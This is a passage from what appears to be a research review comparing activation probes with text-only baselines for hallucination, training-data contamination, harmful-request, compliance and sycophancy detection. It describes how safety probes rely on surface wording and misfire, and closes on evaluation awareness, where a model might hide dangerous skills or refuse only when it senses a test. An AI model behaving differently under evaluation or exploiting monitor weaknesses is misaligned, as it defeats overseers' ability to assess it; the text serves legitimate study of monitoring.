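| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 0.705 | 0.730 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.660 | 0.761 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.671 | 0.752 |

With 500 questions, the smaller gaps could be due to chance. The gaps of 0.10 and 0.08 in the two largest models are harder to dismiss, especially since the probe had the advantage of its best layer and token position. But each probe had only about 400 training examples for thousands of activation values, so more data might narrow the gap.

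A lower score than output confidence doesn't prove that the probe was reading confidence. But these probes are no evidence of hidden knowledge about errors, since the output already reveals more. Confidence doesn't solve the problem of associated errors, which are wrong answers based on a strong association. In the LLaMA data from Cheang and colleagues, the probability of the answer detected these errors no better than chance, because it can be as high for them as for right answers.

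The choice of baseline can change the conclusion. *Confidence Without Cause* (Mishra, Sharma and Kumar, November 2026) tested whether a probe could predict when irrelevant details would lower a model's confidence. In one problem, the model has to find an object's kinetic energy, and the irrelevant detail is the floor area of the laboratory. Each problem has four versions that differ only in the irrelevant detail. A problem counts as sensitive if changing the detail lowers the log probability of the correct answer by at least 0.5, which cuts the probability by about 39% or more. Sensitivity differs from hallucination because the model may still answer every version of a sensitive problem correctly.

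On 135 problems, the probe for Qwen2.5-7B had an AUROC of 0.760, compared with 0.651 for a classifier trained on the words of the prompt. But a classifier trained on the entropy of the model's next-token distribution, a measure of how uncertain the model is about its next word, scored 0.727. The probe's lead over the entropy classifier is 0.033, with a 95% interval from −0.074 to +0.141, so the data do not show which of the two is better.

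Mishra and colleagues calculated the interval by repeatedly resampling the problems and scoring both predictors on each resample. This paired comparison removes the variation caused by some samples being easier than others, and they recommend it as standard practice. A probe trained to predict correct answers scored 0.766 on the sensitivity labels, slightly above the sensitivity probe, so question difficulty is a possible explanation here too.

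The probe may add information to simpler signals whether or not it outperforms them. Adding activations to a model that already combined nine measurements, including entropy and prompt length, raised its AUROC from 0.705 to 0.772. The interval for this gain runs from −0.001 to +0.137, so the result is suggestive, but a larger set of problems would be needed to settle the question.

### A signal before the answer begins

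Roy and colleagues reply that probes have a different advantage because they can flag a question before the model writes anything. A system could then look up the answer or decline to respond. The confidence of a complete answer can only be measured after the model has written it.

The early signal was modest, with probe AUROCs just before the first answer token ranging from 0.48 to 0.66 (0.63 for Qwen2.5-7B). In two of the seven models, the probe was significantly better at this point than four tokens later (p = 0.012 and 0.038). Neither difference remains significant after a standard correction for testing seven models, which requires the smallest p-value to be below about 0.007. Brzezinka likewise found that detectors that use the finished answer predict errors better on average than those that run before it, although the familiarity probe was competitive among the early detectors.

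Some measures of confidence are available just as early, because a model computes a probability for every possible first token before it writes one. The entropy baseline that came so close to the probe in the physics problems uses these probabilities. So does the one-word confidence score that slightly outperformed the probe on new topics in the study by Seo and colleagues. Asking for a one-word answer helps because the first token is then part of the answer rather than an opening such as "The".

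An early probe may also mostly read the word that the model is about to write. Kazei trained probes to separate upcoming refusals from wrong answers, and for Qwen3-1.7B the probe beat the strongest question-only baseline by 7.4 points. When Kazei multiplied the probe's direction by the model's output matrix, the ten highest-scoring tokens were all variants of "as". Nearly all of the model's refusals began "As of my knowledge cutoff". The probe predicted refusals before they appeared, but the model's probability for "As" as the next token might have predicted them equally well.

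## Training-data probes, easy text and newer text

Output probabilities are an alternative to hallucination probes for detecting errors. They are also the usual starting point for membership inference, the task of determining whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Texts in the training data are members, and all others are non-members.

A benchmark is contaminated when its text appears in a model's training data. A model that has memorised the questions may get a score that doesn't reflect the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. For example, contamination could make a model look more dangerous than it is on a test of hacking skills, or safer than it is on a test of refusals.

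Test scores alone rarely show whether a model was trained on the test problems. GSM1k is a set of 1,000 arithmetic problems commissioned to match GSM8K, a widely used benchmark. *Excess Separability* recounts that some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems. These models may have memorised the old problems, but the new ones may also be slightly harder, or the models may have adapted to GSM8K's style. Detectors therefore check the model's output probabilities or activations for traces of the text itself.

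### Low loss on memorised text and on easy text

A low loss can suggest that a text was in a model's training data, because training lowers the loss on those texts. But many texts outside the training data also have a low loss because they are easy to predict, as Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert note in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026).

One remedy is to measure how easy the text is for a second model, the reference model, which has not seen it:

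score = reference model's loss − target model's loss

Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Text | Seen by the target? | Target's loss | Reference's loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal boilerplate | No | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Rare passage, memorised | Yes | 2.4 | 3.1 | 0.7 |

Raw loss wrongly ranks the boilerplate as the more likely member. The corrected score ranks the rare passage higher, because the target model gives each of its tokens about twice the probability that the reference model does (e^0.7 ≈ 2), while the two models predict the boilerplate equally well.

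The correction works only with a suitable reference model. Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, point out that it is hard to know whether the reference has memorised the text too. If it had, its loss on the rare passage might also be 2.4, and the score would fall to zero. Scores also shift if the reference's training data runs a year later than the target's. Unseen text about that year will then have a higher loss under the target than under the reference, so it will score lower than unseen older text. *Gap-K%* (2026) adds that suitable reference models are costly and often impractical to obtain for large pretrained models.

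Other methods don't need a reference model. The zlib method divides the loss by the text's size after ordinary file compression, and Min-K% uses only the least probable tokens.

Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a review of the field, compared detectors on a model whose training data contained synthetic passages repeated 10, 100 or 1,000 times. New passages from the same generator served as non-members, so the two groups differed only in whether the model had seen them. The AUROCs were:

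| Detector | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw loss | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Min-K% | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Loss relative to a reference model | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Activation probe | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

The reference model helps most, though it had the advantage of being a LLaMA-2 model, and LLaMA-2 also generated the passages. The activation probe does no better than chance even when the training data contains 1,000 copies of a passage. Its developers train it on a version of the model fine-tuned on known documents, then apply it to the original model. This works only if both models encode memorization along the same activation direction.

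The ideal reference would be the same model trained in the same way but without the text. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, made such pairs of models by further training a small Pythia model with and without 200 benchmark questions. They measured the gap in loss between those questions and 200 held-out ones, then subtracted the same gap in the clean model. On a scale based on the spread of the clean model's scores, the remaining gap was 1.01 for exact copies of the questions, 0.70 for paraphrases and 0.44 for questions with shuffled words. When the training data included only the answers, the raw gap was 0.19, which would have looked like weak evidence of contamination on its own. But the clean model had about the same gap, so subtracting it left −0.01.

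### Classifiers that never consult the model

Few models have such a twin, so researchers assembled test sets for existing models. The best known is WikiMIA, from 2023. Its members are excerpts from Wikipedia event pages written before 2017, and its non-members are from pages written after the start of 2023. For any model trained between those dates, the labels are probably right, but they also divide the text exactly by age.

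In 2024, two teams independently tested what a classifier could do with the text alone. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, did so for eight datasets and matched or beat the best published detector on all of them. Four of the results were:

| Dataset | Measure | Best published detector | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Members caught at 5% false alarms | 43.2% | 94.7% |
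| BookMIA | AUROC | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Project Gutenberg books | Members caught at 1% false alarms | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| Physics and computing papers, one month apart | Members caught at 1% false alarms | 2.5% | 2.7% |

On WikiMIA, a rule that needs no training beats the published result. It classifies a text as a member of the training data if the latest date in the text is before 2023, and it catches 52.3% of members. Meeus and colleagues found that their word classifier relied on "2014", "2022" and "2023".

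Other cues were less obvious. The Gutenberg books all first appeared between 1850 and 1910, but the website had changed the file extension in its standard preface from .htm to .html. The papers came from February and March 2023, and the March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4", which was released that month, or a tag for a conference with a March deadline.

Das and colleagues overstate their result when they describe the published detectors as performing "worse than chance". The text-only classifiers usually learned from labelled examples of the same dataset, while many of the detectors used no labels. On BookMIA, the text-only score also fell to 0.80, below the published detector score of 0.88, when no author appeared in both the training and test data. But 0.80 is still far above the 0.5 expected by chance, so the detector's 0.88 could come largely from the age and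 style of the books.

Direct evidence also shows that detectors respond to the age of text. Earlier in 2024, another team had found that detectors scored better on Pythia models as the gap in dates between members and non-members grew. A model trained on text up to 2020 should predict later names and topics less well, so its loss will be higher on newer text whether or not it has memorised anything.

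### Random splits and what overlap does to them

The simplest fix is to assign texts to training and test sets at random before training. The Pile, which Pythia was trained on, has such a split, and so do the collections from the DataComp-LM project. Meeus and colleagues tested eleven detectors on Pythia-6.9B, using six kinds of text from the Pile. The word classifier scored near chance (0.48 to 0.53), as it should with a random split, but so did the detectors (0.47 to 0.54).

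These low scores don't prove that the model memorized nothing, because the non-members partly overlap with its training data. On average, 32.5% of the seven-token sequences in the Pile's held-out Wikipedia articles also occur in the Pile's training data. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) adds that a lightly edited training text no longer matches the original string but may still reveal what the model learned from the original.

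Removing non-members that overlap with the training data can bring the confound back. When another team removed every text with more than 20% overlap, the word classifier's AUROC rose to between 0.54 and 0.86, depending on the kind of text. The texts left after a strict filter are unusual, which makes them easy to recognise by their words.

For models without a random split, Meeus and colleagues suggest comparing texts from just before and just after the end of the training data. With papers from February and March 2023, their word classifier scored only 0.53, and the detectors were again close to chance. The table above shows that a score of 0.53 does not quite rule out a difference in wording, because an average measure can miss a few giveaway words. Those words were enough to match the best published detector at a 1% false-alarm rate.

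### Subtracting what the text alone reveals

An activation probe can use the same differences in date and wording. The probe that failed on the synthetic passages had an AUROC of 0.70 on WikiMIA, the highest in its developers' comparison. It scored 0.54 and 0.52 on models trained on benchmark questions once or twice, where the split did not depend on dates.

In August 2026, Florian Braun's *Excess Separability* proposed a way to separate a model's memory of texts from differences in their wording. The method compares texts suspected of being in the training data, such as benchmark questions, with reference texts the model has not seen. At each layer, a linear probe is used to distinguish the two sets from activations before the answer begins. Otherwise, the probe could detect how well the model handles the correct answer, which contamination also improves.

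The excess at layer ℓ is

Δ(ℓ) = probe's accuracy at layer ℓ − surface classifier's accuracy

where both accuracies average the results on the two sets. The surface classifier is the same kind of linear model, trained on the same texts, but it sees only features that do not depend on the audited model having memorised anything:

- the average of the token embeddings, before any layer has processed them
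- counts of character sequences three to five characters long
- length, the shares of digits and punctuation, variety of vocabulary and average word length
- loss statistics from a separate reference model that never trained on the texts

The last group of features covers easy text, and the others cover much of what changes with date, topic and layout. A positive excess shows only that the probe beat a surface classifier using these features. If the suspect questions needed more steps of reasoning than the reference questions, for instance, the probe might detect a difference that the surface classifier missed.

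Braun also reruns the whole procedure with random labels. The excess should then be about zero, and a consistently positive value would indicate that information had leaked from the test data into training. Like other shuffled-label controls, this one does not test for memorised words.

The excess is an unsafe test of contamination. In simulations with no contamination, Braun enlarged the surface classifier from 96 features to 1,200. Its accuracy fell from 65% to 57%, because the useful features were harder to find among so many. The largest excess across layers then falsely indicated contamination in 99% of runs, up from 3%. Adding features to a text-only baseline therefore doesn't necessarily strengthen it, and a probe can appear to beat the baseline just because the baseline was harder to train.

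Braun still reports the excess but bases the verdict on how the probe's accuracy changes from layer to layer:

T = Σ w(ℓ) · [probe's accuracy at ℓ − placebo's accuracy at ℓ]

The weights w(ℓ) rise with depth and add to zero, so subtracting the same surface accuracy at every layer would not change the result. The placebo is a second probe that separates two groups of reference texts chosen to differ in some surface feature. The model has seen neither group, so the placebo measures how much surface differences alone change accuracy across layers. On WikiMIA, the placebo's accuracy varied by 13 to 29 percentage points between layers, so the correction matters in practice. To get a p-value, Braun shuffles the labels many times and refits the probe each time.

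The results on Pythia models and on a separate 1.4-billion-parameter model were:

| Texts | Surface classifier | Result |
|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | 86% | No verdict |
| Pile training texts against held-out ones | 49–52% | No contamination detected, p = 0.94 to 1.00 |
| PIQA questions, seen 7 times | 51% | p = 0.0075 with the full text, 0.91 with the question only |
| PIQA questions, seen 50 times | 51–52% | p = 0.21 with the full text, 0.08 with the question only |

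The method abstains on WikiMIA because the surface classifier can already tell the sets apart. The PIQA questions are the best test because the 1.4-billion-parameter model's developers deliberately added a random subset of them to its training data, so the seen and unseen questions differ only by chance.

One PIQA result looks significant, but Braun gives good reasons to distrust it. Seeing the questions 50 times should leave a stronger trace than seeing them 7 times, yet the p-value for the full text is higher. The result also depends on the placebo, which comes from a partly random split of the reference texts. When Braun repeated the split, the correction varied 1.3 to 1.6 times as much as the shuffled-label scores. Allowing for this raises the p-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745, so the test is again inconclusive.

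The method therefore avoided false alarms on these models, but it failed to detect contamination in a model that had seen the questions 50 times. In simulations, it needs a difference of about one to two percentage points between the first layer and the peak to succeed 80% of the time, so it could miss a weaker trace. The rising weights could also hide a trace that is strongest in the early layers. The method is unusable for closed models and for the many benchmarks that have no comparable set of unseen questions.

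### Matched benchmarks and the old datasets

To address the date shift, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, searched the public training data of the OLMo 2 model family for members whose combined vocabulary was as close as possible to that of the non-members. They also matched dates and quality scores where available. A classifier given only the words scored between 0.48 and 0.52 on all nine kinds of text.

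Of 15 detectors that needed no labels, the simple zlib method did best, with an average AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.58 across all 15. On GSM8K questions, which typically appeared six times in the training data, zlib reached 0.89 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.99 for the 32-billion-parameter one, even though the word classifier was near chance. *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations* (2026) is therefore too sweeping in describing earlier methods as no better than random on matched data.

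Shi and colleagues then replaced the matched members with randomly chosen ones. On web pages about mathematics, the AUROC of raw perplexity rose by 0.29, while zlib's fell by 0.31. A mismatch between the sets can therefore hide memorisation as well as create a false sign of it, so subtracting a fixed amount from an old score won't correct it.

A weak detector can still be useful for a whole benchmark, because small differences add up over many questions. Shihab and colleagues give an approximate formula for the number of questions needed to detect contamination 80% of the time with 5% false alarms:

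m ≈ (2.49 / (α · e))²

where α is the share of the benchmark that the model saw, and e is the difference between the average scores of seen and unseen questions, in standard deviations. An AUROC of 0.68 corresponds to an e of about 0.66 if the scores are normally distributed with equal spread. The formula then gives about 14 questions if the model saw the whole benchmark and about 1,400 if it saw a tenth.

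The formula gives sample sizes that are too small. In nine experiments where it predicted an 80% chance of detection, the actual chance was between 1% and 74%. Shihab and colleagues now choose the sample size by simulating the test, which raised the chance to between 79% and 92% in eight of the nine experiments. In the ninth, the procedure produced no recommended size. They also interpret an audit only if a text-only classifier fails to distinguish seen from unseen texts. The classifier scored 0.95 when the two sets came from different collections, and 0.48 to 0.54 when they were random halves of one collection.

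Combining evidence across a whole dataset does not remove the confound. Zarzecki and colleagues audited 25 models with three methods designed for whole datasets, and only 201 of 335 results were correct. One method compares a benchmark's training questions with its test questions. It correctly flagged GSM8K in three OLMo 2 models, but also flagged MMLU and DROP, which the team counts as absent from OLMo 2's training data. The team suggests this happened because the training and test questions differed in difficulty or style.

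Das and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the old datasets should probably be discarded, but researchers still use them. *Calibrating Post-Training Feature Shifts for LLM Data Contamination Detection* (August 2026) reports results on both WikiMIA and BookMIA. Hallinan and colleagues acknowledge the date shift but keep both datasets because there are few alternatives for closed models, whose training data is unknown.

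They also built a harder version of WikiMIA, which *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) uses alongside BookMIA. This benchmark pairs a Wikipedia summary from 2016 with the same article's summary from 2024 or later, and keeps their lengths within 20% of each other. The pairing removes most differences in topic, but the newer summary can still mention later events, so a text-only classifier is still needed as a check.

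## Harmful-request probes compared with word-count classifiers

Developers already use probes as safeguards to flag harmful requests, and text-only classifiers are just as important a check on these probes. A typical training set combines a published collection of harmful requests with an ordinary collection of harmless ones. Different people wrote the two collections for different purposes, so the requests differ in vocabulary and phrasing as well as harmfulness, and a probe can use any of these differences to tell them apart.

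Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained harmful-request probes on seven models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, using the last layer's activation at the last token of each request. (The grammaticality probes came from a different team, whose first author is also called Wang.) On held-out requests from the same datasets, the probes were right more than 98% of the time. Naive Bayes classifiers that used only counts of words and short word sequences did almost as well, with accuracy ranging from 84% to 100% and mostly above 95%.

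The probes did much worse on datasets they had not seen. The harmless training requests always came from a collection called Alpaca, and the harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The table shows how many requests two of the models' probes flagged in three new datasets:

| Model and source of harmful training requests | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
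|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b, BeaverTailsEval | 15.4% | 29.5% | 34.2% |
| Gemma-3-4b, ForbiddenQuestions | 9.4% | 7.5% | 11.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BeaverTailsEval | 14.4% | 13.0% | 16.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, ForbiddenQuestions | 5.4% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

In the last row, the probe flags harmless requests more than ten times as often as harmful ones. A misplaced threshold alone can cause low accuracy on new data, but it is unlikely to explain this result. Sentence form may partly explain it, since ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca and AdvBench consist mostly of instructions. A probe that had learned to separate questions from instructions would classify nearly all of AdvBench as harmless.

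The naive Bayes result shows that surface cues are enough to separate the original datasets, but it doesn't show that the probes use those cues. A probe that detected only harm would also score close to 100% on these datasets. Finding out what a probe uses requires varying the harm and the surface cues separately.

### Removing the harm from a request

Wang and colleagues did this with two rounds of rewriting by GPT-4o. In the first round, it replaced the harmful words and kept the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". In the second, it paraphrased these harmless requests to change their phrasing too. For AdvBench, with Alpaca as the harmless training set, the probes' accuracy was:

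| Model | Original requests | Harm removed, phrasing kept | Harm removed, phrasing changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The rewritten requests are harmless, so the right answer in the first column differs from the right answer in the other two. The Gemma probe's accuracy of 24.4% means it wrongly flagged about three in four of them. After the paraphrase, it flagged 17.3%.

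This is good evidence that the probes rely heavily on phrasing. They may also respond to harm, since removing it from the requests cut the share that the Gemma probe flagged from about 99% to 76%. But that step also removed the alarming words, which can trigger a probe on their own. Wang and colleagues found that the probes flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to "kill" a Python process.

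The rewriting may also have introduced a confound. GPT-4o was told to substitute harmless words that sound or look like the originals, and its instructions included the example of replacing "launder money" with "lauder clothes". Some of the rewritten requests are therefore odd English, whereas the harmless requests in the training data are mostly fluent. A probe that flagged odd text would make the same mistakes, and the paraphrase probably changed the phrasing and made the text more natural. Making similar word swaps in ordinary Alpaca requests would separate the two explanations. If the probe started flagging those requests, it would be responding to the oddness.

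Accuracy also doesn't measure how far the scores moved. A probe could score every original request above its harmless rewrite and still flag both if the threshold were below both scores. The AUROC between originals and rewrites would show whether a better threshold could separate them. Wang and colleagues instead plotted the activations along the two directions in which they varied most, and the originals and rewrites overlap in that plot. But harm could still vary along a direction the plot leaves out.

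Changing the layer or the type of classifier made little difference, and probes on models without instruction training failed in the same way. Even on the first layer, where activations still mostly reflect individual words, probes reached 94% to 98% within a dataset.

Wang and colleagues argue that models understand harmfulness, because three of them classified requests correctly 96.5% to 100% of the time when asked directly. But the requests came only from Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench, so a model that relied on alarming words might also do well. Asking the models about the harmless rewrites would be a better test. A model may also work out whether a request is harmful only when asked, which would leave less for a probe to detect during normal use.

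### Training on harmless requests that look harmful

The obvious fix is to train the probe on additional harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones. Balancing the training data removed much of a confound's effect in Klein's experiments with restaurant and product reviews, which suggests that this should help. Using the rewrites above would be risky, because if all the oddly worded requests in the training data were harmless, a probe could learn to treat odd wording as a sign of safety.

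*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) describes this kind of repair for probes meant to detect malicious instructions in the material an AI agent reads. In the standard training data, malicious passages differ from harmless ones in their position or in what the agent has read, and no harmless passage shares their formatting. The repair adds harmless passages with the same position and formatting, so neither feature reveals the label.

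*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tests probes trained on XSTest, a dataset in which alarming words appear in both harmful and harmless requests. On XSTest itself, the probes had AUROCs of 0.878 to 0.931, against 0.728 for the best text-only classifier, so they were using more than isolated words.

The advantage shrank on OR-Bench, a dataset from another group that used a different method to write harmless requests that sound harmful. The four probes scored 0.669 to 0.840 and the text-only classifier 0.640. At their default thresholds, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless requests. A threshold that caught 90% of the harmful requests in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of those in OR-Bench. Matched training data therefore helps mainly with the type of matching it contains. For the probes that Wang and colleagues tested, it would probably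 reduce false alarms on similar rewrites but wouldn't guarantee good performance on other datasets.

Another option is to select data that cannot be classified by word counts. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) started with 161,430 harmful prompts and trained a classifier on weighted word counts to distinguish them from harmless ones. In each round, it kept the half that the classifier separated least well. After further filtering, 13,527 prompts remained. This method doesn't require guessing which words matter, but it may also concentrate labelling errors, because a word-count classifier would have difficulty separating a harmless prompt mislabelled "harmful" from other harmless prompts. The labels came from the original dataset, and nobody rechecked whether each prompt was harmful.

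### Probes that do better than word counts

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, took more care over the training data from the start. Their probes were meant to detect whether a conversation could lead to significant real-world harm, as medical or investment advice can. They had GPT-4o write pairs of high- and low-stakes texts that were as similar as possible, varied the tone, length, language and style, and removed texts with giveaway words such as "trivial". A word-count classifier still labelled 88.9% of the training data correctly.

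The Llama-3.3-70B probe, trained on synthetic texts, averaged an AUROC of about 0.916 on six outside datasets, including medical reports and social media posts. A word-count classifier trained on the same texts did far worse. The outside datasets use considerably different vocabulary from the training texts, so the probe must have learned something more general than a list of words.

A probe that transfers better than a word-count classifier may still be reading a surface feature. A word-count classifier can't use words missing from its training data, while a language model has learned that "haemorrhage" and "emergency" are both alarming. A probe that detected alarming vocabulary in general would therefore transfer much better than word counts. McKenzie and colleagues found signs of this. Their probe flagged a question about picking up a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes,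 but not the same question without the word "emergency". They also reported the average perplexity of each dataset, but comparing the high- and low-stakes texts within each dataset would be more useful for ruling out perplexity as a confound.

A more powerful text-only classifier wouldn't necessarily be a better control. Whether a conversation is high-stakes depends mostly on its text, so a powerful enough classifier would detect the target itself. McKenzie and colleagues trained small and medium-sized language models to detect high-stakes conversations, and the medium-sized ones matched the probe. That match is weak evidence about whether the probe relies on confounds, because a text-only baseline can test for them only if it is too simple to detect the target.

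Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Safety Probes*, also found that probes clearly outperformed word counts on harmful requests. They trained a word-count classifier and probes of four models on one collection, then tested them on 800 requests from another source. The probes had AUROCs of 0.873 to 0.886, against 0.607 for word counts. These probes may have transferred better than the earlier ones partly because their harmful training requests came from HarmBench, which is mostly instructions, like Alpaca, so sentence form would have been less useful as a shortcut. AUROC also doesn't penalise a probe for a badly placed threshold.

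The margins are much smaller for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, generated conversations in which a user rejects the model's correction or its neutral view, and the model either gives in or holds its position. They balanced the average length of the two groups. The AUROCs for telling them apart were:

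| Model | Type of claim | Word counts | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Factual | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Opinion | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Factual | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Opinion | 0.91 | 0.93 |

Baez and colleagues report that the probes beat the word-count classifiers by 0.03 to 0.08 AUROC on Llama and 0.01 to 0.03 on Gemma. They conclude that the Llama probes capture at least some information beyond the wording, and that the Gemma probe may rely partly on surface features. The smaller leads could also be due to chance. With about 100 conversations in each test set, an AUROC near 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.03, although averaging over five random splits reduces this.

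The word-count classifiers' high scores are unsurprising here because the probe reads the activation after the model has finished answering. By then, the text usually shows whether the model complied with the request.

The wording may also affect the study's main conclusion, that Gemma represents factual and opinion sycophancy similarly and Llama does not. On Gemma, probes trained on one type scored 0.87 and 0.91 on the other, compared with 0.61 and 0.70 on Llama. But Gemma also seems to use stock phrases. In the published examples, both non-sycophantic answers start with "Okay, I understand you disagree", while the sycophantic ones say the user is "right to" object. A classifier that recognised such phrases would also transfer between the two types. Testing the word-count classifier on the opposite type would show how much of the transfer the phrases explain.

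### Benchmarks whose text gives away the label

A comparison with word counts is useful only if the benchmark leaves the probe room to do better. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, checked this for seven public benchmarks of compliance, meaning whether a case or a response follows a written rule. They compared a mass-mean probe with the best word-count classifier that never saw the rule:

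| Benchmark | Word counts (AUROC) | Probe (AUROC) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynaBench | 0.98 | 0.78 | Unusable |
| AIReg-Bench | 0.96 | 0.94 | Unusable |
| SafePyramid | over 0.90 | 0.87 | Unusable |
| OmniCompliance | 0.90 | 0.95 | Unusable |
| CompliBench | 0.88 | 0.70 | Borderline |
| FlexBench | 0.80 | 0.83 | Usable |
| IFEval | 0.57 | 0.63 | Usable |

Only two of the seven passed. Information theory explains why the others are a problem. Let Y be the label, A the activation and S surface features such as word counts. The information that the activation adds to the surface features cannot exceed the uncertainty about the label that those features leave:

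I(A; Y | S) ≤ H(Y | S)

If a word-count classifier is 98% accurate on a balanced benchmark, at most about 0.14 bits of the original 1 bit of uncertainty about the label remain once the word counts are known. A probe that detects harmful requests and one that only tracks word counts can then get almost the same score, so the score doesn't show which one the researchers have built.

The probe beats word counts on OmniCompliance, but it narrowly missed the target that Sadhu and colleagues had set in advance. Each case originally included its outcome, such as a fine for privacy violations. Deleting the outcome lowered the probe's average AUROC only from 0.968 to 0.952, since the rest of the description still gave away the label. The team then tried other simple baselines, including a direction for positive and negative sentiment fitted to film reviews, which detected rule violations with an average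 AUROC of 0.914. The probe beat the strongest baseline by a significant margin in 11 of 20 subject areas, and the target was 12.

Expert labels don't solve the problem either. Human experts labelled AIReg-Bench, but the style of the documents still predicts the labels. On SafePyramid, the conversation alone doesn't predict the label, but the rule alone does, because some rules appear mostly with violations.

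On DynaBench, a word-count classifier works only when it is trained on part of the test set. When trained on the official training data, it scores near chance on the test set. Probes fitted to the test set are therefore more likely to rely on word counts than probes fitted to the training data.

### Deleting and crossing the rules

Sadhu and colleagues also tested whether their probe used the rule. On OmniCompliance, its AUROC was 0.952 with the right rule, 0.955 with no rule and 0.955 with a rule from a different subject area. With the rule but no case, the AUROC fell to 0.563. The probe was detecting cases that sound like violations, regardless of the rule.

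They then built a crossed benchmark of 200 sets, each with two rules and two cases. In one set, a bank may use simplified checks on dormant accounts below a certain balance:

| | Retail account with $2,500 | Institutional account with $2,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits: retail $1,000, institutional $5,000 | Violation | Compliant |
| Limits: retail $5,000, institutional $1,000 | Compliant | Violation |

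Every rule and every case appears once with each label, so neither alone predicts the answer. Word-count classifiers scored exactly 0.500, even when given both the rule and the case. Existing probes scored 0.50 to 0.54. The best probe trained on the new data reached 0.670 and got all four answers right in 11% of sets, compared with 6.25% for guessing.

The probes may have failed because they read activations before any reasoning, when the models had not yet compared the case with the rule. Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.507 when it had to judge each case in a single token. This rose to 0.849, on a sample of 40 sets, when it could reason step by step.

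Sadhu and colleagues also tested how well a probe transfers to new sources by combining eleven compliance and safety datasets and holding out one at a time for testing. The probe and the word-count classifier both averaged 0.728, but their scores differed widely on some datasets. The probe scored 0.783 on OmniCompliance, where the classifier scored 0.523, but only 0.549 on a set of legal questions, where the classifier scored 0.865. Average scores can make a probe look redundant even when it and the word-count classifier succeed on different data.

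### Harmful requests and unsafe answers

Even a probe that detects harmful requests perfectly may not predict what the model will do. Li and colleagues give the example of a user who asks Llama-3.1-8B for a graphic depiction of domestic violence, which the model refuses to write. A probe for harmful requests gives the prompt a score of 0.998, while a probe for unsafe answers gives it 0.069. Both scores are correct, since the request is harmful and the refusal is safe, but only the second predicts the model's behaviour.

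In the team's main comparison, probes for harmful requests had an average AUROC of 0.98 for detecting such requests across four models, but only 0.83 for predicting unsafe answers. A pooled score from three separate safety classifiers reached 0.90 for requests and 0.84 for answers, so the probes outperformed the classifiers only at detecting requests. In a test that varied the persona in the conversation, answer length alone predicted the outcome on Llama with an AUROC of 0.995, compared with 0.728 for the probe.

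The main comparison had flaws that Li and colleagues acknowledge. The prompts contained item numbers that correlated with the labels, and some requests appeared in both the training and test data. In a later study, the team fixed both problems and trained new probes on whether the answer was unsafe, using only the activation just before the answer began:

| Model | All requests (AUROC) | Harmful requests only (AUROC) | Unsafe answers out of 1,000 |
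|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.983 | 0.973 | 49 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.938 | 0.898 | 52 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.899 | 0.810 | 174 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.889 | 0.850 | 42 |

The column for harmful requests is the most informative because a probe that detected only whether a request was harmful would score about 0.5 there. Activations can therefore help predict unsafe answers if the probe is trained on the right labels. But a model may refuse some kinds of harmful request more reliably than others, so a probe that recognised only the topic could also beat 0.5. A word-count classifier trained on the same labels and tested only on the harmful requests would show how much of the result can be explained by topic. Li and colleagues took their labels from other language models, so the probes may also have learned some of those models' errors.

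## Evaluation-awareness probes and the layout of benchmarks

Safety tests are informative only if a model behaves in the test as it would in ordinary use. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it. A model with this ability could hide dangerous skills, or refuse harmful requests, only while under test. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave harmful requests to 35 open models. On average, the models complied with 18% of the plain requests, 13% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the response, and 12% when it said the situation was real. The drop in compliance is therefore not specific to prompts that mention a test.

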